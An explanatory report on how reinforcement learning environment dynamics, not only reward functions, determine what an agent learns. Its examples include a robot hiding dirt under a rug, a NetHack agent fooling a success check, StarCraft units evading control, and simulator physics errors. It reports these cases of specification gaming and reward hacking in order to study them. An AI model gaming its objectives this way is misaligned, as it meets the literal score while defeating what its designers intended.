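# Environment dynamics as an implicit specification alongside the reward function

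## What does a designer specify when setting up a reinforcement learning task?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each step, and gradually changes how it acts so that the sum of those numbers rises. This report examines the claim that the reward function, the rule that produces the numbers, is only part of how a designer specifies what the agent should do, although people usually think of it as the whole specification. Which behaviour scores best depends just as much on how actions change the world, which actions the agent has, and what ends an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). A designer who leaves something out of those rules, or gets one wrong, can train behaviour that nobody intended.

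*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated cleaning robot on a floor of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a disposal bin. The reward is the number of cells that a sensor does not read as dirty. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin, one load at a time. It can also put a rug over the dirt, and the sensor reads a covered cell as clean. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered the dirt reached the maximum score of 24 every time and disposed of nothing, while one that carried the dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 of the four loads on average. A neural network that Osei trained on the sensor's count ended up using the rug and delivering nothing. Osei included the rug on purpose and trained the network on a single layout, so the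 result demonstrates a mechanism but does not indicate how often it occurs.

A goal alone does not determine behaviour, and this is an old point. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) wrote that the rational action depends on the performance measure, which is the only one of the four factors that states the goal, and on what the agent has perceived, what it knows about its environment, and the actions it can perform.

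### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a setup is the Markov decision process (MDP). Authors differ slightly on which parts they list, but the cleaning floor example has all the usual ones.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including what each cell contains, where the robot is, and whether it is carrying a load. It is complete in the sense of the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything needed to work out what can happen next, so the earlier history adds nothing. The action set is everything the agent can do at a given moment. Osei's robot has six actions (four moves, vacuum, cover). *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments, defines actions more broadly to include any mechanism through which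 the agent can influence what happens later, including the text it generates and the requests it sends to other software.

The transition rules give the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, usually written T(s′ | s, a). On the cleaning floor, vacuuming a dirty cell empties it if the robot carries nothing, and vacuuming on the bin drops the load. The limit of one load at a time is also a transition rule, though this is easy to forget. A starting distribution fixes where episodes begin.

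The reward function R assigns a number to each step. Osei trains on the change in the sensor's count, so each cell that stops reading as dirty gives a reward of 1. The reward also includes a guidance term to speed up learning, of a kind that does not change which policy is best. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Osei sets it to 0.95, so a reward 40 steps away counts for about 0.13 of an immediate one.

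The last part is the termination condition, which ends the episode after 40 steps in the cleaning-floor example. It can be written as part of either the transition rules or the objective. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, compares the two. The classical approach makes termination a transition rule by moving the agent to an extra state that it can never leave and that gives zero reward forever. White's alternative makes termination part of the objective by sending the agent back to the start and setting the discount on that one transition to zero, so that later rewards don't count. Both approaches give the same total reward.

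### Return and the optimal policy

A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return is their weighted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a policy, J(π), is its average return, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. Training searches for an optimal policy but may stop well short of one.

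Suppose the robot stands on a dirty cell, a second dirty cell is two moves away, and the bin is four moves from each. If the robot covers the first cell, then walks to the second and covers it, the rewards arrive at steps 0 and 3 and the return is 1 + 0.95³, about 1.86. If it vacuums the first cell, empties the load into the bin and then vacuums the second cell, the rewards arrive at steps 0 and 10 and the return is lower, 1 + 0.95¹⁰, about 1.60. With no discounting and plenty of time, both routes would return exactly 2, because the sensor's count gives the same reward for either. The advantage of using the rug comes from the discount factor, the position of the bin, the one-load limit and the fact that the robot has a rug.

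There is a compact way to write this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from Edinburgh and Stanford, uses the identity

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The reward function supplies R. The transition rules, together with the policy and the starting distribution, supply F. Someone who has written down R has fixed one factor of a product, and it is possible to prove that the same R can favour different behaviour once the other factor changes.

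When several agents share an environment, the corresponding model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Shapley introduced in 1953. In *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) describe a model in which each agent has its own action set and reward function, while the next state depends on the joint action, the combination of all the agents' actions at that step. If each of N agents has ten actions, there are 10ᴺ joint actions. For any one agent, the others are effectively part of the environment, and their behavior changes as they learn, so the same action in the same state can start to have different results. An optimal policy is also harder to define, because raising one agent's return may lower another's, and someone has to decide what counts as success for the whole group.

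### The designer's wish, the designer's picture, and the environment

An MDP does not record where its parts came from or whether the designer understood them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) adds a true reward function, which would score behaviour as the designer really wants, and a world model, which is an MDP without rewards in which the designer believes the agent will act. Both are separate from the MDP in which the agent actually acts. The designer writes a proxy reward function, which ought to produce behaviour in the world model that is good according to the true reward.

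Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to pick a given proxy to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If that is right, a reward function is evidence of what the designer wants only relative to that environment. In their example, a designer pictures lawns and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava. In a world without lava, a reward that ignores lava and a reward that penalises it produce the same behaviour, so the designer has no reason to notice which one she wrote.

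On the cleaning floor, the designer wants dirt to end up in the bin. Suppose the designer assumes that the robot can only move and vacuum. Under that assumption, the sensor's count is a decent reward, because the robot carries one load at a time and needs at least three deliveries to make all four cells read clean. But the environment also contains a rug, which can hide dirt from the sensor. Possibilities and constraints that the designer leaves out in this way are usually called unmodelled dynamics.

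Most such omissions are unintentional. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, describe them as "details that simply never occurred to the designer", and expect more of them as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail. Even people who program their own simulator are at risk, because it can contain bugs that they never noticed and that an agent finds. A simulator also differs from the part of the world it represents.

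### Two usages of "task specification"

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines specification in general roughly as conveying to a machine learning system what its designers would like it to do. In reinforcement learning, "task specification" has a narrow and a broad usage, which differ on whether features of the environment, such as a rug, are part of the task.

In the narrow usage, a task is added to an existing environment. For Luo and colleagues, the environment consists of the states, the action set and the transition rules, which they describe as the immutable laws of the agent's world. The task consists of the reward function, the starting distribution, the discount factor and the horizon or termination condition. White drew much the same distinction a decade earlier, but used the discount to represent termination. The distinction is useful because one maze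 can support many tasks (find the exit, patrol the corridors, avoid the traps), and researchers testing whether a skill transfers need to vary the goal while keeping the maze fixed, or the reverse.

"Immutable" is a misleading word for the environment's laws, because somebody chose them, in most cases the same person who wrote the reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, describes a robotics project that traded one engineering problem for another. Instead of hard-coding the robot's behaviour, the engineers made many decisions about the MDP to design an environment that reinforcement learning could solve. The reward function is also less separate from the environment than it looks on paper, and it is not a portable statement of a goal. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) objects that reward values often have to change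 when the environment does, so a designer may need to try several reward structures in the target environment before one gives the desired behaviour.

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover reward design, the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards. The diagrams in their post, however, pair algorithm design with reward design and have no box for the environment. The broad usage is more useful for explaining why an agent learned what it did, so from here on "task specification" means everything the designer fixes that determines which behaviour scores best, namely the reward function and the environment dynamics. Environment dynamics means the transition rules, the action set and the termination condition. Including termination departs from Luo and colleagues and from White, but it agrees with the classical formulation, in which an ending is a state with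 no way out. The discount factor is grouped with the reward because it only sets the weights in the sum.

### Specification gaming and its two sources

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many people call this "reward hacking", and the terms are interchangeable here, but some authors use them more narrowly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function, which doesn't obviously cover loopholes elsewhere. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for what happens during training and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026)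 group cases by where the flaw is. Some agents gamed the training signal, while others broke constraints that the developers thought the environment imposed. They add that these categories overlap somewhat.

Reward misspecification means that the written reward function ranks outcomes differently from the designer's wishes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes this exact. Hold the environment fixed, let R be the written reward and U the true one, and write J(π; R) for the value of a policy under R. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

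J(π; R) > J(π′; R) while J(π; U) < J(π′; U).

An incomplete reward can still pass this test. Suppose a homeowner values a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen at 1 each. A reward that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, never reverses the owner's ranking; at worst it ties two outcomes that the owner ranks differently. A reward that counts only the attic does reverse the ranking, because it puts a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

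Environment misspecification means that the environment dynamics differ from those the designer assumed when writing the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a definition that fits, built as a mirror image of the one for rewards. Hold the reward fixed, let P be the transition rules in the designer's picture and T the actual ones, and ask whether

J(π; P) > J(π′; P) while J(π; T) < J(π′; T).

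The paper is about an agent that plans with an imperfect model of the world, so applying the inequality to a designer's assumptions is an extension. The extension is useful because every picture of an environment is wrong somewhere, and the inequality separates the harmless differences from those that change which behaviour does best. The definition takes the action set as given, so it doesn't directly cover missing actions, but one can treat an action the designer overlooked as one the designer believed to have no effect.

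The code alone may not reveal which kind of misspecification has occurred. If Osei's designer knew about the rug and still chose to count cells that read as clean, the fault lies in the reward. If the designer thought the robot could only vacuum, the reward was adequate for the intended environment, and the fault lies in the designer's understanding of the actual one. The program and the behavior the robot learns are the same in both cases. The choice of repair doesn't settle the question either. Osei kept the rug and changed the reward, adding a penalty of 2 for each use of the rug and for any load still undelivered at the end. After retraining with demonstrations of actual cleaning mixed into the data, the robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four loads. Deleting the cover action would also have stopped the robot from covering dirt, without any change to the reward.

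## Can the same reward function ask for different behaviour in different environments?

In most reinforcement learning tasks, as with the cleaning robot, changing only the environment can change what the agent learns. This is because the reward function only ranks outcomes, while the environment dynamics determine which outcomes the agent can reach and how much reward it gains or loses on the way. The optimal policy therefore depends on both the reward function and the dynamics.

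### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel to a goal square in a warehouse. It gets +10 when the parcel reaches the goal and −1 for every step, with no discounting. The episode ends on delivery or after 20 steps. A partition stands between the robot and the goal, and the way round it takes 12 steps.

Driving round the partition returns 10 − 12 = −2. Standing still until time runs out returns −20, and a slow delivery that takes 15 steps returns −5. Training only compares policies with each other, so it doesn't matter that the best return is negative. The best policy is to drive round the partition without delay, which is also what the designer wants.

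Now suppose the robot can drive straight through the partition, perhaps because the partition is a plastic curtain, or because this is a simulator and someone forgot the code that stops the robot at a wall. The robot can then deliver the parcel in 2 steps, for a return of 8.

If the partition is solid again and the robot has a "throw" action that lands the parcel on the goal in one step, throwing returns 9. The reward depends on whether the parcel reaches the goal, not on the parcel's condition.

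In the last environment, the robot no longer has the throw action, and driving into a ditch one step from the start ends the episode. The robot gets −1 for this, one point better than a delivery, because ending the episode early stops the step penalties.

| Environment | Best behaviour | Steps | Parcel delivered | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the designer pictured it | Drive round the partition | 12 | Yes | −2 |
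| Partition not solid | Drive through the partition | 2 | Yes | 8 |
| "Throw" action available | Throw the parcel | 1 | Yes | 9 |
| Ditch ends the episode | Drive into the ditch | 1 | No | −1 |

Every row uses the same reward function, which gives a return of 10D − N, where N is the number of steps and D is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. In the original warehouse, the robot can either deliver in 12 to 20 steps or take 20 steps without delivering. Each change to the environment makes a new combination of N and D possible, and the new combination has a higher return than any that was possible before.

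A change in the dynamics can also remove options. If stacked pallets make the route longer than 20 steps, the parcel can't arrive in time and every policy gets a return of −20. The reward function then gives the robot no reason to do one thing rather than another, although the designer's wishes haven't changed.

The parts of the environment also interact. A delivery that takes n steps returns 10 − n, which is more than the robot gets for driving into the ditch whenever n is less than 11. With a 9-step route, a well-trained robot would drive past the ditch every time, and the designer might never learn that the ditch ends the episode. Someone could then lengthen the route to 12 steps by rearranging the shelves, retrain the robot, and find that it drives into the ditch.

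All three cases meet the previous section's definition of environment misspecification, if we stretch it to cover actions and endings. Suppose the designer believes that the partition is solid, that throwing has no effect, and that the ditch would trap the robot while the clock keeps running. Then driving at the partition, throwing, and driving into the ditch would all return −20, the same as standing still, and the 12-step route would return 18 points more, so her reasoning about the reward is correct for the warehouse she has in mind.

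### A recycling robot

The warehouse example is somewhat contrived because each change adds a new option. Much smaller changes can have the same effect. In *Importance of Environment Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Farsang and Szegletes (2021) studied a standard textbook example, a robot that collects empty cans in an office. They varied its rewards and transition probabilities but gave it no new options.

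The robot's battery is either high or low. With a high battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. With a low battery it can also recharge. In the experiment on probabilities, searching earns a reward of 1, waiting and recharging earn 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot searches with a high battery, the battery stays high with probability α. If it searches with a low battery, the battery holds out with probability β and the robot earns 1. Otherwise the battery dies, the staff have to carry the robot to its charger, and it gets −3.

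Farsang and Szegletes solved the Bellman optimality equations instead of training an agent. These equations define the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, averaged over the possible outcomes. The answers are therefore exact, so a surprising policy can't be the result of a poor learning algorithm.

When the battery is low, recharging is the best action for most values of β, but searching takes over once β is high enough. With α at 0.3, their equations put the switch at a β of about 0.87. The immediate reward that the robot can expect from searching on a low battery is

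β × 1 + (1 − β) × (−3) = 4β − 3,

which is −0.6 when β is 0.6, and +0.6 when β is 0.9. The rewards of 1 and −3 stay as they are, but the robot can expect to collect them in different proportions.

Changing the reward can produce the same switch. With β fixed at 0.6, searching on a low battery becomes the best action once the penalty for a rescue is milder than about −0.67. The designer can therefore get the robot to search on a low battery by reducing the penalty for a rescue or by making a rescue less likely.

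In another experiment, Farsang and Szegletes varied the reward for waiting, which is the same whether the robot's battery is high or low. Waiting becomes the best action once its reward passes about 0.55 when the battery is low, but only once it passes 1 when the battery is high. They attribute the difference to the transition probabilities, which give the robot different prospects in the two states.

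Some changes in the dynamics don't change the best action, though. When the battery was high, searching remained the best action for every tested combination of α and β. The effect of the dynamics on the best action varies between tasks, and even between states within one task.

### Identical on one grid, opposite on another

In both examples, the best action can change while the reward function stays the same. A more extreme case comes from research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe two reward functions that are identical under one set of transition rules and opposite under another.

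The setting is a square grid that wraps around, so an agent that moves off the right-hand edge reappears on the left. The grid has no walls or corners, and every cell is like every other. The agent can choose up, down, left or right. On the exact grid, each action moves the agent one cell in the chosen direction. On the slippery grid, an agent that chooses "right" ends up one cell to the right, up-right or down-right, each with probability one third, and the other three actions slip in the same way.

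Both reward functions depend only on where the agent lands relative to where it was:

| Agent lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 |
| Up-right | 1 | 5 |
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Down-right | 1 | −1 |
| Down | 0 | 0 |
| Down-left | −1 | 1 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left | −1 | −5 |

(The published diagram has 3 and −3 where this table has 5 and −5. With 3s, the averages under B come out at a third of those under A, so the two functions still rank policies alike, but an exact match needs 5s.)

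On the exact grid, the agent never moves diagonally, so the 5 and the −5 never enter the sum. Choosing "right" earns 1 under A and −1 under B, and choosing "left" earns the reverse. Going right forever is therefore the best policy under A and the worst under B. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is 10 under A and −10 under B.

On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 on average under A, and (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1 under B. Choosing "left" earns −1 on average under both. The diagonal rewards cancel for "up" and "down", so they average 0 under both. Every policy therefore has the same value under A as under B, and the best policy is to always choose "right".

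So an agent trained with reward B goes right on the slippery grid and left on the exact grid. The two environments differ only in how reliably the agent's movements follow its choices.

The example illustrates a general theorem. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of three kinds of change turns one into the other. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. After discounting, the amount added when the agent enters a state cancels the amount subtracted when it leaves, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

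The remaining change is the one at work on the grid. It moves reward around among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′),

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. Skalse and Abate call it S′-redistribution. The transition rules T appear in the condition itself. Rewards A and B satisfy it with the slippery grid's rules and violate it with the exact grid's. Whether two reward functions amount to the same thing is therefore not a question that one can settle by looking at the reward functions.

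### Learning a reward under the wrong transition rules

Skalse and Abate were interested in how this affects inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose an algorithm observes an expert who always goes right on the slippery grid. Rewards A and B explain the behaviour equally well, and more data from the same grid will never distinguish them. If the expert's true reward is A but the algorithm infers B, a robot trained with B for the exact grid will go left.

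The algorithm might also assume the wrong grid for the expert. Skalse and Abate measure how bad the result can be using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5, which means that their rankings have little to do with each other. Skalse and Abate prove that if the algorithm assumes transition rules that differ even slightly from the true ones, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This holds for the three usual assumptions about how an expert behaves, one in which the expert acts optimally and two that allow for some randomness.

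Suppose an action has two possible results, X and Y. Under one set of rules, each has probability 0.5. Under another, X has probability 0.51 and Y has 0.49. A reward of 0 for both results averages 0 under either set. A reward of +50 for X and −50 for Y also averages 0 under the even odds, but under the uneven odds it averages 0.51 × 50 − 0.49 × 50 = 1. Swapping the signs gives −1, and changing the size of the rewards gives any other average. Behaviour under the even odds therefore places no limit on what the action is worth under the uneven odds, even if the two sets of rules differ only in this one state and action.

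Even if the algorithm has the right transition rules for the environment where it watches the expert, the learned reward can also fail when someone uses it in a different environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward functions consistent with the expert's behaviour will then include some that are opposites in the new environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) had already described the consequence for robots that learn in a simulator and work in the real world. If the transition rules differ in enough states, a reward learned in the simulator is essentially unconstrained in the real world.

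These results are about guarantees and don't imply that learned rewards usually fail. In the example with X and Y, the opposing rewards have to grow as the two sets of rules get closer, from ±50 for a discrepancy of 0.01 to ±500 for 0.001. An algorithm that prefers small or simple rewards would probably not choose such large values, but its preference only helps if the expert's true reward is small or simple too. Skalse and Abate argue more generally that assumptions about the algorithm alone, or about the true reward alone, change little, while restricting both together can help.

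In their example of a restriction that works, rewards may depend only on the state and the action, not on the next state. Then no two different reward functions are related by S′-redistribution, and the theorems about wrong transition rules no longer apply. Even so, the algorithm may not be robust, and the true reward must also have this form. This limits a designer who cares about results. Rewritten as a reward for the action alone, the recycling robot's gamble has a reward of 4β − 3. The reward function now contains the transition probability β, so someone will have to update it when the battery ages.

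Another remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment. A single step on the exact grid would show whether the expert's reward is A or B.

Similar problems can arise when engineers write rewards by hand instead of using an algorithm to infer them, as the example of the designer and the lava showed. An engineer who tuned a reward on the slippery grid until the behaviour looked right could end up with B.

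### Are the dynamics instructions or facts?

One could accept every calculation so far and still object to calling the dynamics a "specification". A taxi driver's route depends on both the passenger's destination and the roads, but nobody would call the road map part of the passenger's instructions. If a bridge closes, the driver takes another route, but the passenger still wants to go to the same place. On this view, the reward function is the instruction and the dynamics are facts about the setting, so the warehouse example shows only that sensible behaviour depends on the facts.

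*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats a reward function as a compact statement of an agent's preferences and, following Stuart Russell, as inherently more transferable than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, but the reward function still applies and at most has to be extended to new states.

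The wrap-around grid, where a change in noise turned right into left, is compatible with the survey's point if that point is about an agent's actual preferences. Someone who values movements according to reward B should go left on the exact grid, so for that person B has transferred correctly. The problem arises when the designer wants A but has B instead. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) draws the same distinction using the example of a person who demonstrates how to bake a cake. If the robot will only ever work in that person's kitchen, any reward that produces the right behaviour there will do. In another kitchen the robot may have options that never came up during training, so it becomes important for the candidate rewards to include the true one.

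There is some evidence that a reward function can be wrong without anyone noticing in the original environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined reward functions learned for simple gridworlds and found one that returned nearly 0 in a situation where it should have returned 1. The paper concludes that learned rewards sometimes work by luck, because many different reward functions encourage the same behaviour in any one environment. It also describes a change to the environment after which an agent following its learned reward would get no true reward, although this seems to be a thought experiment rather than a test.

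The objection is partly right, because a change in behaviour is not in itself a fault. If the partition in the warehouse is a curtain that robots are supposed to drive through, then a return of 8 is a good result. People use reinforcement learning in large part because they can state a goal and let the agent find a way to reach it.

But suppose people work behind the partition, and the designer doesn't want a robot driving through there. She didn't write a penalty for it because she thought the partition already made it impossible. The reward function then expresses only part of what she wants, and if the partition is soft enough to drive through, nothing enforces the rest. The taxi passenger who says "the airport, as fast as you can" is similarly relying on the fact that the driver can't cut through the park. A rule of the environment acts as an instruction wherever the designer cares about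 something but leaves it out of the reward because she expects the rule to ensure it. One way to check whether she was relying on such a rule is to ask whether she would still accept the behaviour after learning how the robot managed it.

How much of the objection still holds depends on who makes the rules. In a simulator, people write them. A simulated partition is solid only if code stops the robot there. The designer could have written that code, a penalty for crossing the line, or both (whether a penalty is a good substitute is a separate question). The learning algorithm receives states and rewards, which don't show which lines of code were meant as physics and which as instructions. For simulators, then, dynamics are part of the specification, with one exception: people don't intend everything they write. They may accept a physics engine's default settings or introduce a bug, and so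 allow behaviour that nobody meant to allow. Such accidents still help determine the trained behaviour.

Many simulators also represent a real place, so their rules can be false as well as badly chosen. Making the simulated partition solid will train a robot to drive round it, but the partition in the real warehouse will still be a curtain that the robot can drive through. The robot will probably keep taking the long way if it stopped learning when it left the simulator, though it may find the short cut if it continues to learn on site.

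In the physical world, the designer has to take the transition rules as given. Nobody decides that a dropped parcel falls, and calling gravity an instruction would add nothing, so the objection mostly succeeds for these rules. But designers still make many decisions about a physical setting. They can bolt a partition to the floor, fill in a ditch, buy a robot without a throwing arm, or decide when a run ends. Those choices are specification in the ordinary sense, even if nobody records them next to the reward function.

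A designer writes a reward that is good enough given what she believes about the physical environment, but it may not be good enough if one of those beliefs is false or stops being true. For example, when the recycling robot's battery is new, β is 0.9 and searching on a low charge is the best action. As the battery wears out, β falls below 0.87 and recharging becomes the best action. A robot with a fixed policy would keep searching on a low charge, and staff would have to carry it to its charger more often, even though its code, reward and policy had not changed.

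### What could "just as much" mean?

This report's opening claim that the best behaviour depends "just as much" on the dynamics as on the reward has a reading that is true and fairly precise. In the previous section, a policy's value was written as a sum of rewards, each multiplied by a discounted count of how often the policy earns it. Skalse and Abate point out that one can compute these counts without knowing the reward function. The dynamics determine which sets of counts are possible, and the reward function supplies the weights for comparing them. In general, identifying the best policy requires both, so asking which contributes more is a bit like asking whether a rectangle's area depends more on its length or its width.

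"Just as much" can be treated as a measurement only in special cases, such as the warehouse with the ditch. There, the designer can make delivery the best policy again by raising its reward above 11 or by shortening the route to fewer than 11 steps. Every step costs one point, so removing a step is worth the same as adding a point of reward. The recycling robot has no such conversion between reward and dynamics. Reducing the rescue penalty from 3 to less than 0.67 has the same effect on the low-battery choice as raising β from 0.6 to more than 0.87, but the penalty is an amount of reward and β is a probability, so it isn't clear what it would mean to call one change bigger.

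In principle, the reward function gives a designer more control over optimal behaviour than the transition rules do. In any environment, a designer who can set a reward for every action in every state can make any fixed plan optimal by giving 1 for the planned action and 0 for all others. Changing the transition rules can't always do this for a given reward function. If the reward is 1 for choosing "left" and 0 for everything else, no transition rules will make it optimal to choose "right" forever, although removing "left" from the action set would. In a single-step task with a reward attached to each action, the transition rules have no effect on which action is optimal.

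That advantage depends on having a complete list of states and actions, including the throw, the ditch and the gap in the wall, and the warehouse designer's problem was that she didn't have such a list.

Even the size of a mistake in the reward depends on the dynamics. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions with a metric that requires transition rules as an input. The distance between rewards A and B is 0 on the slippery grid and 1 on the exact grid.

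## How do transition rules permit behaviour the designer never considered?

The warehouse robot could drive through its partition because someone forgot the code that would stop it. Mistakes like this are easy to miss. Suppose the partition appears on the designer's screen, but the code that moves the robot only checks for the outer walls. If she tests the simulator by steering the robot round the partition, she won't notice the mistake, because she never steers into it.

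Training starts with a policy that chooses among four moves roughly at random. Most episodes run out of time and return −20. In a few, the robot wanders across the partition and reaches the goal, perhaps after 14 steps, for a return of −4. A typical learning algorithm compares each return with the recent average and makes the actions from better-than-average episodes more likely. The robot therefore crosses the partition more often, reaches the goal sooner, and eventually settles on the 2-step route, which returns 8.

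The intended route round the partition returns 10 points less than the shortcut and is much harder to find. A robot that moves at random has a 1 in 16 chance of starting with the two moves the shortcut needs, but only about a 1 in 17 million chance of producing one particular sequence of 12. It would therefore very likely find the shortcut first.

Ease of discovery can matter even when the score doesn't favour a short cut. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe an experiment with small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. The textbook design needs a delicate balance between the wheels, and only a tiny share of the possible settings produce it. A far larger share makes the robot spin its way towards the light, and some of the robots ended up doing that. (Spinning turned out to be the more robust method, so this was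 a good result.)

A gap in the transition rules affects an agent's behaviour only if training finds it. In the dungeon game NetHack, one benchmark task is to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. Dharna and colleagues recount how an agent from 2024 appeared to succeed 40% of the time. It had actually stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other, randomly chosen monsters. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the success check counted this as reaching it. Earlier methods had not found the trick. The researchers suspected that their agent explored better because its rewards were shaped by a language model's judgements of progress. Krakovna and colleagues had written in 2020 that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one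 would miss.

### Four kinds of gap

Many of the best-documented cases come from evolutionary algorithms, not reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one with a fitness function, and produces the next generation by making random changes to the high scorers. The fitness score corresponds to the return in reinforcement learning, and selection depends only on that score. These cases are therefore good evidence of what an environment permits, but weaker evidence of what a reinforcement learning agent would find in it.

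The cases below illustrate a missing constraint, an approximation that fails at extreme values, a numerical artefact, and a correct rule with unforeseen consequences.

| Case | Reward | Designer's assumption | Actual rule | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint: StarCraft II battles | Winning | The learning programs command their units throughout | Outside a certain area, the game's built-in AI takes command | Leave the area and let the built-in AI fight |
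| Failed approximation: swimming creatures | Speed through water | Creatures gain speed only by pushing against the water | Very fast movements create energy through calculation errors | Twitch small body parts |
| Numerical artefact: aircraft brake | Few penalties for overrunning or for excessive force | Harder braking gives a larger calculated force | A force too large to store can become zero | Brake with enormous force |
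| Unforeseen consequence: walking creatures | Average ground speed | Creatures have to push themselves along | Falling over also produces speed | Grow tall and topple |

The researchers who made the 2019 StarCraft II benchmark were training teams of programs to command units in small battles. Each unit had its own program, but the whole team can count as one agent here. One of the researchers, Jakob Foerster, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and training seemed to be on track until they looked at what the units were doing. The units were running out of the area that the training software controlled, and the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, was doing the fighting. Neither piece of software was obviously faulty on its own, but the combination lacked a rule that kept the units under the learning programs' command.

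The swimming creatures come from work that Karl Sims published in 1994. He evolved bodies made of blocks together with the simple neural networks that controlled them. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which calculates motion in short time steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step. A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows how this can create energy. The weight's energy should never change, but under Euler's method each step multiplies it by

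1 + h²ω²,

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that takes about six seconds per bounce (ω = 1) gains roughly 1% in energy every second. A weight that bounces about five times a second (ω = 30) gains more than 5,000-fold. Someone who tested the simulator on slow movements would see nothing wrong. Sims's creatures had joints instead of springs, but Lehman and colleagues report that integration errors built up in the same way when they moved fast, and rapid twitching drove some of them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

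A later simulator for soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps, and therefore less accurate physics, for robots made of fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During one long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision, and the force that pushed the cells out made the robots vibrate and drift across the floor.

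A simulator's approximations are harder to check when the simulator is a neural network. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to predict what happens next in the video game Doom and then trained an agent inside those predictions. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, or put out their fireballs as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an agent trained this way tends to visit situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. The agent could also read the network's internal state, which gave it more information to exploit than a player sees on the screen. Dharna and colleagues note that learned simulators have become increasingly common.

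In the 1997 aircraft brake experiment, an evolutionary algorithm wrote programs to control a cable that catches landing aircraft. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) describes the scoring for a later version, which penalises a program if the aircraft runs past 335 metres, the force in the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons, the pilot experiences more than 2.8 g, or the force on the hook is more than the aircraft can bear. The most energetic aircraft carry about 88 million joules, so stopping one within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons, and a good program has to brake this hard without exceeding the other limits.

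Feldt expected this to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. When a program braked hard enough, the calculated force became too large for the computer to store and sometimes rolled over to zero, like an old car's odometer passing 99,999, which removed the penalties for excessive force. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) called it crucial that the evaluation environment be free from errors. He wanted diverse programs that would not all fail on the same aircraft, but one simulator scored them all, so an error in it could affect them all.

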